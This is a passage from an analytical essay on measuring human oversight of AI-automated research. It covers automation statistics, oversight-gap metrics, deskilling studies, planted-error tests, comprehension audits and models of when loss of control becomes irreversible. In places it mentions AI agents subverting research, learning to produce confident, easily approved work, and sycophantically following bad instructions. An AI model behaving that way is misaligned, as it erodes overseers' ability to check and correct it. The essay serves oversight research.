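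| 4, leads | Most of the task, from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

In August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at level 3 or higher, and none had reached level 5. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and documents for July. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective", and Anthropic's method relied on an AI model to rate how much AI models contribute.

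The main problem for measuring control is that the definition of level 4 includes a person who supervises, so anyone who uses the 26% as a measure is assuming the supervision they would want to check. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that someone can meet the definition without understanding the work. If a researcher approves whatever Claude produces, her work meets the definition of level 4 but is close to level 5 in practice, and the records that Claude examined might look the same whether or not she checked the work.

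Other companies use different measures. In October, OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that people gave them. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, according to the company's November update. At Google DeepMind, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

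A single team could produce all three figures, so they don't show that OpenAI has automated the most and Google DeepMind the least. Suppose a team has 100 tasks of two to four hours each and gives 50 to agents. The agents finish 23 without help, which is 46% of the tasks they received. They also lead three more that need a correction, so AI leads 26% of the team's work. If the 23 unaided tasks account for 24 of the team's 200 code changes, people had a part in the other 88% of changes.

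OpenAI's rate can also fall as delegation grows. If its researchers began giving agents many more tasks, including harder ones, the agents might complete a smaller share of them. None of the three figures measures whether people could have got a different result if they had wanted one.

METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. It estimated that the ability of Anthropic's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). The estimate measures the pace of improvement, not how well Anthropic's researchers understood what their agents did.

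METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also illustrates how hard it is to collect such data from a company that competes with others. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and list what was missing, but outsiders can't check how it reached those conclusions from the evidence.

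### Metrics for oversight and metrics for output

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose fourteen metrics for companies like these. They define oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. They consider the oversight gap most important, which is the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. They also track oversight capacity, which is how much oversight a company could achieve with its staff, expertise and tools. A company may have more capacity than it uses, because checking takes time and money.

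Suppose 100 of the changes a laboratory's agents make each week need careful review. Staff have time for 80 and review 60, leaving 40 unreviewed. A year later, 500 changes a week need review. With better tools, staff have time for 300 and review 250. The laboratory can truthfully say that it reviews four times as many changes as before, although the number left unreviewed each week has grown from 40 to 250.

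The table sorts the main metrics by what Chan and colleagues use them to track, and adds something that each would leave open.

| Metric | What it tracks | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Oversight and extent of automation | Whether anyone could have decided otherwise |
| How researchers spend their time | Oversight and extent of automation | Whether time spent reviewing finds the errors |
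| Lists of what AI systems have permission to do | Oversight and extent of automation | Whether people could manage if they withdrew a permission |
| Incidents in which AI subverts the research | Oversight | How many incidents nobody noticed |
| Reviews of past defects and how they escaped checks | Oversight | Defects that nobody has found yet |
| AI's scores on research tasks, and trials comparing it with people | Extent of automation and pace of progress | Who directs the work |
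| Staff surveys about productivity | Extent of automation and pace of progress | Whether staff understand what they produce |
| Number of researchers | Extent of automation and pace of progress | Whether those who remain can still check the work |
| How a company divides its computing power, and how much it spends on capital | Extent of automation | Whether people could choose a different direction |

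Chan and colleagues think records of decisions, time and permissions are the easiest place for companies to start on oversight. Reviews of past defects take the most effort. Permission lists seem especially promising because they change before anything goes wrong, while incidents and defects appear only afterwards.

Staff surveys are cheap but easy to get wrong. METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR recommended a larger sample, different framing and more detailed response options.

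According to IT之家's account of Anthropic's September report, the company's agents made over a billion decisions in August, and an automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000. Other software checks completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person.

These figures show how much oversight the company carried out, most of it by software, but not how much the work needed. The monitor may block so little because the agents rarely do anything dangerous or because it misses a lot. Similarly, the company could keep reading 50 transcripts a week while its agents did ten times as much work. To estimate the shortfall in oversight, someone would have to examine a random sample of the transcripts that the software did not flag.

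Bodkin and colleagues argue that no metric from Anthropic or OpenAI measures whether staff understand the work. How often people intervene comes closest, but a researcher who sees a program crash and tells the agent to try again has intervened without understanding anything. They propose oral examinations called comprehension audits instead. They also note that neither company has said what value of any metric would lead it to limit its use of AI.

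In leading open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found that the amount of code had risen while human review comments per line had fallen. The rate was far lower for code from automated accounts. Reviewers may be overwhelmed, but they may also have less to say about routine code, or may have raised their objections with the agent before submitting the code.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* recommends interviews, which help with interpreting the numbers. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who says that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, writes that he barely looks at raw code. Two people can't represent their companies, but their accounts lend support to the more worrying interpretation of the numbers.

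The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. This is a mildly encouraging sign for human control, because reviewers can slow the work only if the company still waits for them. If the bottleneck later disappeared, it would be worth checking whether reviewers had become faster or had stopped reviewing.

### Conversations that could disempower the user

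Records of agents at work don't show whether AI has changed the user's goals. A person who talks to an AI model about her marriage or health may come away with different goals, or with false beliefs about how to reach them. *Who's in Charge?*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai.

The study defines people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, someone might be deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI model might convince her that the forest is scrubland, or pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she doesn't really think so. Or she might be short of time, ask it to draft a public comment, and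 submit one that misstates her view.

This definition of empowerment is narrower than control over outcomes. A prisoner who sees his situation clearly and acts on his own values counts as empowered, though he can change very little. Losing a skill doesn't count as disempowerment unless people need it to see accurately, judge for themselves or act on their values. The study gives the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. By the standard of recovery capacity, those sailors have lost something, because they couldn't fall back on the stars if the satellites failed.

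The researchers used Clio, a tool for analysing conversations without reading users' messages. They rated each conversation for three risks: that it could distort the user's beliefs, that the user was delegating moral judgements to Claude, and that the user was handing over decisions or actions that depend on personal values. They also looked for conditions that might make these risks worse, such as the user being vulnerable or treating Claude as an authority. They mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the person believed or did afterwards.

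Severe cases were uncommon. The most frequent, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, a rate of one in 2,000 would still mean 50,000 cases a day.

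In one pattern, users asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner and received complete messages, emojis included, along with how many hours to wait before sending them. These conversations ran to 50 or 100 exchanges or more. Judged by how often the person took part, they would count as close collaboration, but the users seemed to send what Claude wrote with few or no changes. Some later regretted it, and one told Claude "it wasn't me".

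To see how the risks had changed, the researchers examined conversations that users had given feedback on between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, particularly after May 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but the researchers don't attribute the rise to them. Different people may have begun to leave feedback, or users may have trusted Claude with more personal matters. Only some users rate their conversations, so the trend may not hold for those who don't.

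Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Satisfaction is therefore a bad indicator of this kind of disempowerment, and a company that trained its models to earn good ratings could make the problem worse. In a separate test, a preference model, which scores possible replies during training, sometimes gave the more disempowering reply a higher score, even though its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

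Oberman's model of advice assumes that reliant users approve more, so an advisor gains from cultivating reliance. The ratings are consistent with that assumption but don't establish it, because they show only that users liked a particular conversation, not that growing reliance made them easier to please later. Researchers could test the link by following the same users for several months. They could also ask for a second rating a few weeks after each conversation, when the user has had time to see how the partner replied or whether the advice was sound.

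## Testing whether people can still oversee and take over

Approval records don't show whether the approvers would have caught a serious mistake, or could have done the work themselves if the agent had stopped. The most direct way to find out is to test people, and there is an old argument for expecting some of them to fail.

### Bainbridge's irony

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge considered what happens to the operators of an industrial plant when a computer takes over the controls. Engineers automate the parts of the job they know how to automate, which tend to be routine. The operator keeps the rest, mainly watching the computer and taking over when it can't handle a situation.

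Suppose a furnace operator used to make twenty adjustments a shift, and learned a little from each one about how the furnace responds. A computer now makes the adjustments, and she steps in about once a year, when a sensor has failed or the furnace does something nobody planned for. Her remaining work needs more skill than the old job did, but she no longer gets the practice that gave her the skill. She can't make up for this by watching closely, because people find it very hard to stay alert to a screen where almost nothing happens.

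Bainbridge also saw why the problem might go unnoticed at a plant for years. The first operators after automation can draw on what they remember from running the plant by hand, but their successors won't have that experience.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current AI agents repeat this pattern: "oversight degrades the overseer". A person using an agent has to approve its actions while doing her own work. The agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than she can read them, so she takes shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. The more people rely on such shortcuts, the less they practise the judgement that oversight requires.

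Agents also add a problem that Bainbridge's plants did not have. Unlike the furnace computer, they can learn what reviewers will approve, because developers often train models on people's approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training can make the next version more confident and easier to skim, whether or not its work is better.

Mitchell and colleagues reviewed existing research and ran no experiments. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a user of a search engine judges a document it returns, while a user of an agent must decide whether to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This difference explains why adapting to agents might be harder, but not why people would fail to adapt. Experiments are needed to measure how much skill people lose.

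### Skills that people never acquire

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether programmers learn less when AI helps them. The study recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. After a warm-up, everyone had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

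The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, which published the research. That is a difference of 17 percentage points, which Anthropic describes as 17%, and it means the AI group scored about a quarter lower. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill you would most want in someone checking an agent's code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

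Scores also varied with how people used the assistant. Four participants who delegated all the coding averaged 39%, and four who kept asking the assistant to fix their code averaged 24%. Seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%, close to the group without AI. These subgroups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the more curious programmers may have asked better questions.

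Nobody in this experiment lost a skill, because nobody knew Trio at the start. The same is true of a larger trial in schools, which *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises. Roughly 1,000 pupils practised mathematics either with unrestricted access to GPT-4 or without it. Pupils with access did 48% better during practice than those without, but 17% worse in the exam, which everyone took without AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that a tutoring version with more structured help largely removed the harm.

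Skilled programmers can also fail to understand a particular program. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe. One group used an agent that edited their code directly. The other used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of five lines or fewer, so its users had to write most of the code themselves. The agent group produced a more accurate game but did much worse on questions about their own code. Novices with the agent submitted work as accurate as the experts' but understood it less, so a teacher or employer who looked only at the finished game could not have told the novices from the experts.

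Both groups then had to add features without the agent. The agent group did slightly better despite its quiz results, but it was extending a better program. When Balepur and colleagues controlled for the quality of the first version, the agent group did worse. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, which is now an old model. A stronger agent would probably leave users with an even better program, but it is unclear whether they would understand it any better.

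Willison (2026) relays an anecdote from the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey about a student team she coached. By the seventh or eighth week of a project, the team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but the bigger problem was that none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts fitted together.

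Each kind of gap takes a different amount of time to close. An engineer who has forgotten how a program works may need a week with the code, while one who never learned to program needs years and a teacher.

### Skills that people lose

The best-known evidence of experienced people losing a skill through using AI comes from bowel examinations. Endoscopists look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video as they work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that doctors at four Polish centres did without AI, before and after the centres introduced it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 examinations, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*.

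In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI (22.4%), compared with about 184 expected at the earlier rate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall.

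The study compared two periods and had no group of doctors who worked without AI throughout, so differences between the autumn and winter patients could explain some of the fall. The review found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

By contrast, a longer Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists at one centre from 2021 to 2023 and found no sign of deskilling. Their detection rate without AI did not fall, and the stronger performers improved. But one centre is limited evidence too, and its doctors may have had more unaided practice or better feedback than the Polish ones. For now, the studies suggest that experts can lose a skill within months of getting AI help but don't always.

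Most other experiments are too short to detect lasting loss. In one, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 585 people who could already do simple fractions worked on harder problems with or without AI. The AI group did better until they lost access to it, then solved fewer of the remaining problems than the other group. People don't forget fractions in one sitting, so they had probably practised less or got used to having help. A month-long study by Rani and colleagues, cited in *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), found that people became less accurate at judging new claims on their own, but it had no comparison group.

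Some results are reassuring. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a randomised experiment, found no evidence that using AI harmed people's work after they lost access to it, and less educated participants did modestly better. But the follow-up questions came immediately and were about the problem participants had just worked on, so remembering the AI's answer would have helped. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites a 2024 experiment that also found neither harm nor benefit afterwards. It concludes that the experiments so far do not establish durable skill loss.

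The evidence is therefore stronger that people fail to acquire skills than that they lose skills they already have, which fits Bainbridge's point about successors. A company that tests only its senior staff could get good results every year until they retire, even if their successors never learned the skills.

### Testing people without the agent

In the simplest test, a team randomly picks tasks it normally delegates to AI, does them without AI, and records how well they went and how long they took. This measures part of the team's recovery capacity. The random choice is important because people choosing for themselves will probably pick tasks they remember how to do.

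Measuring people's work with AI is no substitute for testing whether they can oversee it and take over. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles, could ask for AI help in the middle phase, and then had to continue without it. In the last phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. The people who asked for help may have been weaker solvers to begin with, but either way, their performance with AI overstated what they could do alone.

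People's own impressions are also a poor substitute. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), programmers said that with AI they had less control over the design of their code and more often lost track of what it was supposed to do. But they reported practically no change in finding and fixing bugs, which is where Shen and Tamkin's participants fell furthest behind.

Unaided tests have problems of their own:

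- A low score means little without a baseline from before the agent arrived.
- It is hard to stop people using AI on the quiet. Balepur and colleagues gave their comparison group a limited chatbot partly for this reason.
- The test is also practice. If a company tests the same five people every month, they may stay sharp while everyone else declines.
- Small samples reveal little. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one, a hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations in each period. The 19 doctors averaged about 38 each, enough to say something about the group but hardly anything about one doctor.

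The test can also harm people. If the software finds more adenomas, each patient examined without it faces a higher risk of a missed one. A hospital could instead have doctors mark up recorded videos, but that would test only whether they can spot adenomas, not how well they handle the camera.

### Planting errors

Testing people without AI help shows whether they can do the work, but overseers mostly review it, and their approval rates are weak evidence of how well they do so. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests sending overseers examples they should flag and checking whether they do. Mitchell and colleagues call such examples canaries and propose giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or retraining.

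Suppose a company slips 20 known errors into the 200 changes an engineer reviews in a month. She could catch all 20 by rejecting everything, so the company also has to count how many of the 180 ordinary changes she rejects without good reason.

Suppose a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%, and finds 30 real errors in the same month. If real errors are about as hard to spot as planted ones, those 30 are about 60% of the total, so there were about 50 and she missed about 20. An ordinary log could not show how many she missed. The estimate of 20 is rough because, with only 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

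The assumption about difficulty is the weak point, because people plant errors they can think of, such as a wrong currency or a missing security check, while the most damaging errors may be ones nobody thought of. Reviewers might also learn what planted errors look like and search for those. Somebody has to remove every planted error before the work goes live.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results in performance reviews. Reviewers would then have a reason to find out where the planted errors are. A company could instead treat the exercise as training and show reviewers what they missed. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), students who worked with AI code containing deliberate bugs reported that it gave them practice in reading, tracing and repairing programs.

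The need for such a test seems clear. In a small survey of programmers, *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it, and 99% had at some point accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. About half of those with eight or more years' experience read every line, compared with roughly one in ten of those with less. The less experienced programmers may become more careful with time, or the habit may come from having learned to program before AI wrote code.

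### Comprehension audits

A reviewer can catch planted errors in individual changes without understanding the system as a whole. To test for that understanding, Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit for AI companies, in which the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to independent auditors, much as a student defends a thesis.

It works in six stages. Auditors first learn how the company's systems and processes work. They then monitor its research, including code changes, experiments and upcoming releases. They select some of this work to audit, partly at random and partly because the records look worrying. They prepare without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody can cram. After the meeting they grade the team, which can appeal, and the company has to act on the result. Finally, they look for trends across audits and adjust the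 standards.

In the meeting, which might last ninety minutes, staff can use AI to find and display their work but not to analyse it or answer questions. They need to thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves and the process they followed, and be reasonably familiar with the results. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because no one in the industry can fully explain that yet. The team passes if, for each important point, at least one member can answer questions about it.

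| Result | Reason | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass | Somebody understood every important part | Work continues, perhaps with optional advice |
| Conditional pass | A gap in a less critical part, for example after someone left | A manager must close the gap by a deadline |
| Failure | One critical gap, or a pattern of gaps in an important part | The team pauses the work, and the company can't release anything that depends on it, even internally, until auditors confirm that the gap is closed |
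| Unable to assess | The meeting didn't happen in time | The same restrictions apply until it does |
| Repeated failures | The unit keeps failing | The unit loses its authority to release, rolls back affected releases and adds safeguards |

Failing is not supposed to affect anyone's performance review. The aim is to keep people honest about what they don't know.

One of the paper's invented cases shows what the auditors are looking for. A team has built software, about 70% of it written by agents, that trains many versions of a model and promotes the best one. The team leader explains the design well. An auditor asks what happens to a training run that stops early, and the leader says the software leaves it out of the ranking. The auditor asks to see where, and a colleague finds that the software instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished model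 could therefore have been promoted, and the leader doesn't know whether one was. The team fails, although people had reviewed every change and all the automated tests had passed.

In the other case, an engineer gets a strange test result, reruns the test and reports the normal result from the second run. This is poor science, but the team passes the audit because the engineer knows what was skipped and can discuss what it might affect. An audit can therefore pass work that is wrong.

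The number of audits a company needs depends on how common failure is. If a share f of its work would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A 99% chance of finding one takes 17 audits if f is 25%, and 90 if f is 5%. Passing all 17 audits would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 16%.

No AI company has yet run one of these audits, so nobody knows whether two auditors would give the same team the same grade. Bodkin and colleagues want a pilot to test this, and set a target of 90% agreement.

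### Human review in open-source AI projects

To see whether human attention is already declining, Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. Between the two periods, the median regular contributor's lines of code per quarter rose 183%, from about 6,300 to about 17,700.

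The share of changes that got any human review hardly moved for most contributors. It stayed near 80% for changes with no detectable AI use. For changes with detectable AI use, the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when projects are weighted by number of contributors instead of volume of changes.

By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of the early 2024 level on changes without detectable AI use, and to 36% on changes with it. Some of this drop comes from the growth in code. The amount of code grew 2.8-fold, so even if reviewers had written as many comments as before, comments per line would have fallen to about 35% of the earlier level. The figures could therefore mean that reviewers are working as hard as ever on far more code rather than giving up, though each line still gets less attention.

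Review fell most among 42 prolific accounts, each of which merged at least 300 changes in some quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and under 30% at the lowest point since (about 40% counting only projects that were active throughout). Over the same period, the accounts' share of all merged changes rose from under 5% to 15%. Bodkin and colleagues selected the accounts by volume and did not check how much of their code came from AI, so these figures can't be taken as the review rate for agents.

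None of these figures measures understanding, and Bodkin and colleagues would use them only to decide where to audit. In the invented case, the auditors noticed the team because its output had tripled while comments per line fell.

### How much understanding is enough?

All three tests need a pass mark. In *Position*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) propose the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, the minimum a person in a given role must understand about a task for their oversight of AI to be real. The person must be able to check more than whether the output looks plausible, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when the work should stop or go to someone else. Strength in one of these abilities doesn't make up for weakness in another.

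This requires less than being able to do the job by hand. A programmer doesn't need to remember a language's syntax, but she needs to know what must always be true of the program and how it could fail. For software, Lin and colleagues suggest testing this by planting a bug and asking her to diagnose it without AI. They say that when somebody has fallen below the threshold, debugging turns into asking the AI again. The engineer with ten agents had reached that point when she told them to fix the double charges and then had nothing else to try.

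Below the threshold, a person may still be called the overseer and sign every approval, but her oversight is nominal. The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system can understand its capabilities and limits, but doesn't specify how well. A company could satisfy a loose reading of this requirement with someone who has no real control and is mainly there to take the blame. Lin and colleagues argue that responsibility should go with the ability to check and intervene. Where nobody can have that ability, the company should redesign the system, narrow the person's role or move the responsibility to whoever set things up that way.

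The threshold is the least convincing part of the proposal. Lin and colleagues hold that oversight tends to collapse at a critical point rather than decline steadily, but they have not measured such a point for any task. Their main argument is that AI makes up for people's missing knowledge on ordinary days, so the gap appears only when something goes wrong. That is a good reason to expect people to discover the loss suddenly, but the loss itself could be gradual, in which case regular tests would detect it well before any collapse. An organisation would still have to choose a pass mark based on how much risk it would accept, as with a driving test.

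### Does the overseer need to understand the work?

People don't think a hospital director has lost control of the hospital because she can't perform heart surgery. Similarly, a person who manages AI agents may not need to know more about their work than the director knows about her surgeons' work.

The director can manage without surgical skill because other people have it. If a surgeon's patients keep dying, she can ask another surgeon to look at the cases, one who trained separately and has his own reputation to protect. So the objection is right about the individual manager, who shouldn't fail a test because she can't write the payment system herself. But she has to be able to call on somebody who can, which makes the tests more useful for a whole organisation or profession than for one person. The online shop should be tested on whether it could hire someone within a week who would understand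 the code.

Managing people also depends on their speaking up. Tomašev and colleagues borrow aviation's idea of an authority gradient, a gap in experience or status so wide that the junior person doesn't voice concerns. When a person delegates to an agent, the agent may go along with a bad instruction because its training rewarded it for pleasing users, and the person may not challenge an agent that seems to know far more than she does.

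A human reviewer might get help from other AI systems, which can read everything, don't tire, and in Claude Code's case may already have made sessions safer than manual approval did. Suppose the reviewer catches 60% of errors and an AI checker catches 80%. If they make mistakes independently, only 8% of errors get past both. But if the reviewer comes to trust the checker and stops looking, 20% get through, and she contributes less than she would have without it. A checker built on the agent's own model may also catch fewer than 80% of errors.

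A team can find out which of these happens in its own case by planting errors, having people review the work with and without the checker, and counting how many errors get through. Where people using the checker do clearly better, insisting on unaided review would be foolish. Testing people without the checker still shows what the team could do if the checker failed or its developer changed it.

Tests also take time, and people adopt agents to save time. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that oversight can be burdensome enough to undermine the reason for using an agent. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 comprehension audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of company staff time (about seven per audit), plus the work of bringing the auditors in. A leading AI company could easily manage this, but the three bakeries would need a simpler test,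 such as having the owner do the ordering herself for one week a year.

The hardest objection to answer is that people may understand the work and still be unable to stop it. A commenter on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that planted errors test whether the overseer notices a problem, but an organisation can also fail because it responds slowly to a correct warning, or doesn't respond because admitting the problem could make it liable. An engineer who knows that a release is unsafe may have no power to delay it, or may lose her bonus if she does.

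Mitchell and colleagues would separate the roles so that the person who approves an agent's work doesn't benefit from its release, and would drop targets that reward output alone. The comprehension audit is meant to supply the missing authority by tying releases to its result. This works only as long as the company's leaders honour that rule, and they would be most tempted to make an exception when a competitor was about to release first.

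An organisation can test for this too, by planting an error and tracking what happens after someone reports it. For example, an engineer flags a fault in a payment update the day before launch, and only the head of the company and one auditor know that the fault was planted. The auditor records who hears about it, whether anyone asks the engineer to let it go, and how many hours pass before somebody halts the launch. If nobody does, the auditor has to stop it, and the company learns that the engineer's understanding of the fault made no difference to the outcome.

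## Which indicators would warn in time

A company that tests its people will sometimes find that they no longer catch serious errors, or can't stop a release when they do. The warning is useful only if the company still has time to fix the problem.

### Dependence, costly reversal and irreversible loss

A loss of control is irreversible only if people have also lost any realistic means of restoring their influence. Two milder conditions look similar.

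One indicator is dependence. Hospitals depend on the electricity grid, and switching it off would kill patients, but people still control it. Engineers run the grid, regulators set its rules, and a government can replace its power stations one at a time. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI to the grid to describe "irreversible entanglement", in which switching AI off would become more and more expensive. The comparison is weaker than intended, because people can change how a system works without switching it off.

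The other is difficult reversal. The bakery owner in her sixth year could recover within months. A country whose doctors had forgotten how to diagnose without AI might need a decade, but could still recover with medical schools, usable patient records and a government willing to pay. The loss might be irreversible if the schools had closed, only the AI vendor could read the records, and the ministry could not make the vendor hand them over.

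*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that failing to recover control by a certain date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. It also separates how much influence people have now from the probability that they will lose it for good. For example, two ministries could have equally little influence over their software today but very different prospects of regaining it. Observers can measure present influence, at least roughly, but they have to estimate the chance of permanent loss from people's capacity to recover control.

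### What can make recovery fail

Lost skill is the most obvious obstacle, and sometimes the easiest to remove. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls the loss of an existing skill the most visible harm it discusses, because examiners can compare a doctor's results with earlier ones. In principle, the remedy is simply to bring back the practice that AI displaced. This doesn't help someone who never learned the skill and has no earlier results to compare.

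Taking the AI away may not be enough either. In the mathematical model of *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), a long period of heavy AI use can push people's capacity to adapt below a threshold. Their capacity then keeps falling even after AI use returns to its original level, and recovers only if someone invests directly in rebuilding it or changes the conditions that set the threshold.

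Recovery also needs a way to train people. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model this with an equation for human capability, H:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

D is the share of work that people delegate to AI, α is how fast they learn, and β is how fast they forget. The small number ε is their ability to relearn from almost nothing, which depends on factors such as training programmes, manuals and apprenticeships. Park and colleagues conclude that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover.

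Park and colleagues' equation doesn't support the conclusion that the loss is irreversible. If people stop delegating, D is zero and H always rises. When they cut ε from 0.25 to 0.01, recovery took 78 units of time instead of 28, but it still happened. The loss lasts in their model because people keep delegating for as long as AI is better at the work.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that once an institution's human capacity falls below a critical level, rebuilding it has to compete for money with AI systems that already do the job. Sahoo concludes that a rational institution won't pay to rebuild. That conclusion is too strong, because organisations do pay for spare capacity when they are worried enough about needing it. For example, airline autopilots work well, but the US aviation regulator still recommends that pilots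 do more flying by hand. Competition makes the expense harder for a company to justify if its rivals don't bear it too.

People with the skill and money to take over a system can still struggle if its records are missing. For example, an experienced programmer who takes over a payment system needs to know why it rejects certain cards. If an agent chose to reject them and nobody recorded the reason, she has to work it out herself or risk removing a fraud check.

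Finally, people may lose the power to insist on these repairs. A strike puts little pressure on an employer who doesn't need the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, citizens may likewise have little influence over a state that no longer needs their labour. Sahoo adds that appeals and audits require expertise and standing that people lose as they delegate, so these safeguards are weakest when people most need them. In Sahoo's simulation, safeguards delayed the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35 years but did not prevent it. Those dates depend on the simulation's assumptions, though the argument that delegation weakens safeguards does not.

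A company should report its lowest score on these conditions rather than the average. If it scores 100 on skills, training, records and money but zero on authority, it can't take any work back from its AI agents, even though its average is 80.

### How early the alarm must sound

Suppose the unaided competence of a company's staff falls by 10% a year after it brings in agents. Oversight fails once competence drops below 60% of its starting level. That happens when 0.9ᵗ = 0.6, which gives

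t = ln 0.6 / ln 0.9 ≈ 4.8 years

Rebuilding takes three years, and competence keeps falling until the new people are ready. The company therefore has to start by about year 1.8, when competence is still 82% of what it was. In general,

alarm level = failure level / (1 − yearly fall)ʳ

where r is the rebuilding time in years. Here that is 0.6 / 0.9³, or 0.82.

At 82%, oversight still works and few managers would see a reason to spend money. Surveys seven years apart, like the last two British rounds, could miss the whole episode. If one round took place at the start, competence would be down to 48% by the next, more than two years after oversight had failed. A randomly timed round would have about a one in four chance of coming before the deadline. Even annual tests are barely frequent enough. If the company can't distinguish a fall of less than ten points from chance, it has only the ten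 months between year 1 and year 1.8 to notice the decline.

The deadline is sensitive to every assumption:

| Change to the example | Oversight fails after | Latest time for the alarm | Competence at that time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.8 years | 1.8 years | 82% |
| Competence falls 5% a year | 10 years | 7 years | 70% |
| Competence falls 20% a year | 2.3 years | Before delegation begins | – |
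| Oversight needs 80% of the original competence | 2.1 years | Before delegation begins | – |
| Rebuilding takes one year | 4.8 years | 3.8 years | 67% |
| Rebuilding takes six years | 4.8 years | Before delegation begins | – |
| The company halves the yearly fall as soon as the alarm sounds | 6.4 years | 3.4 years | 70% |
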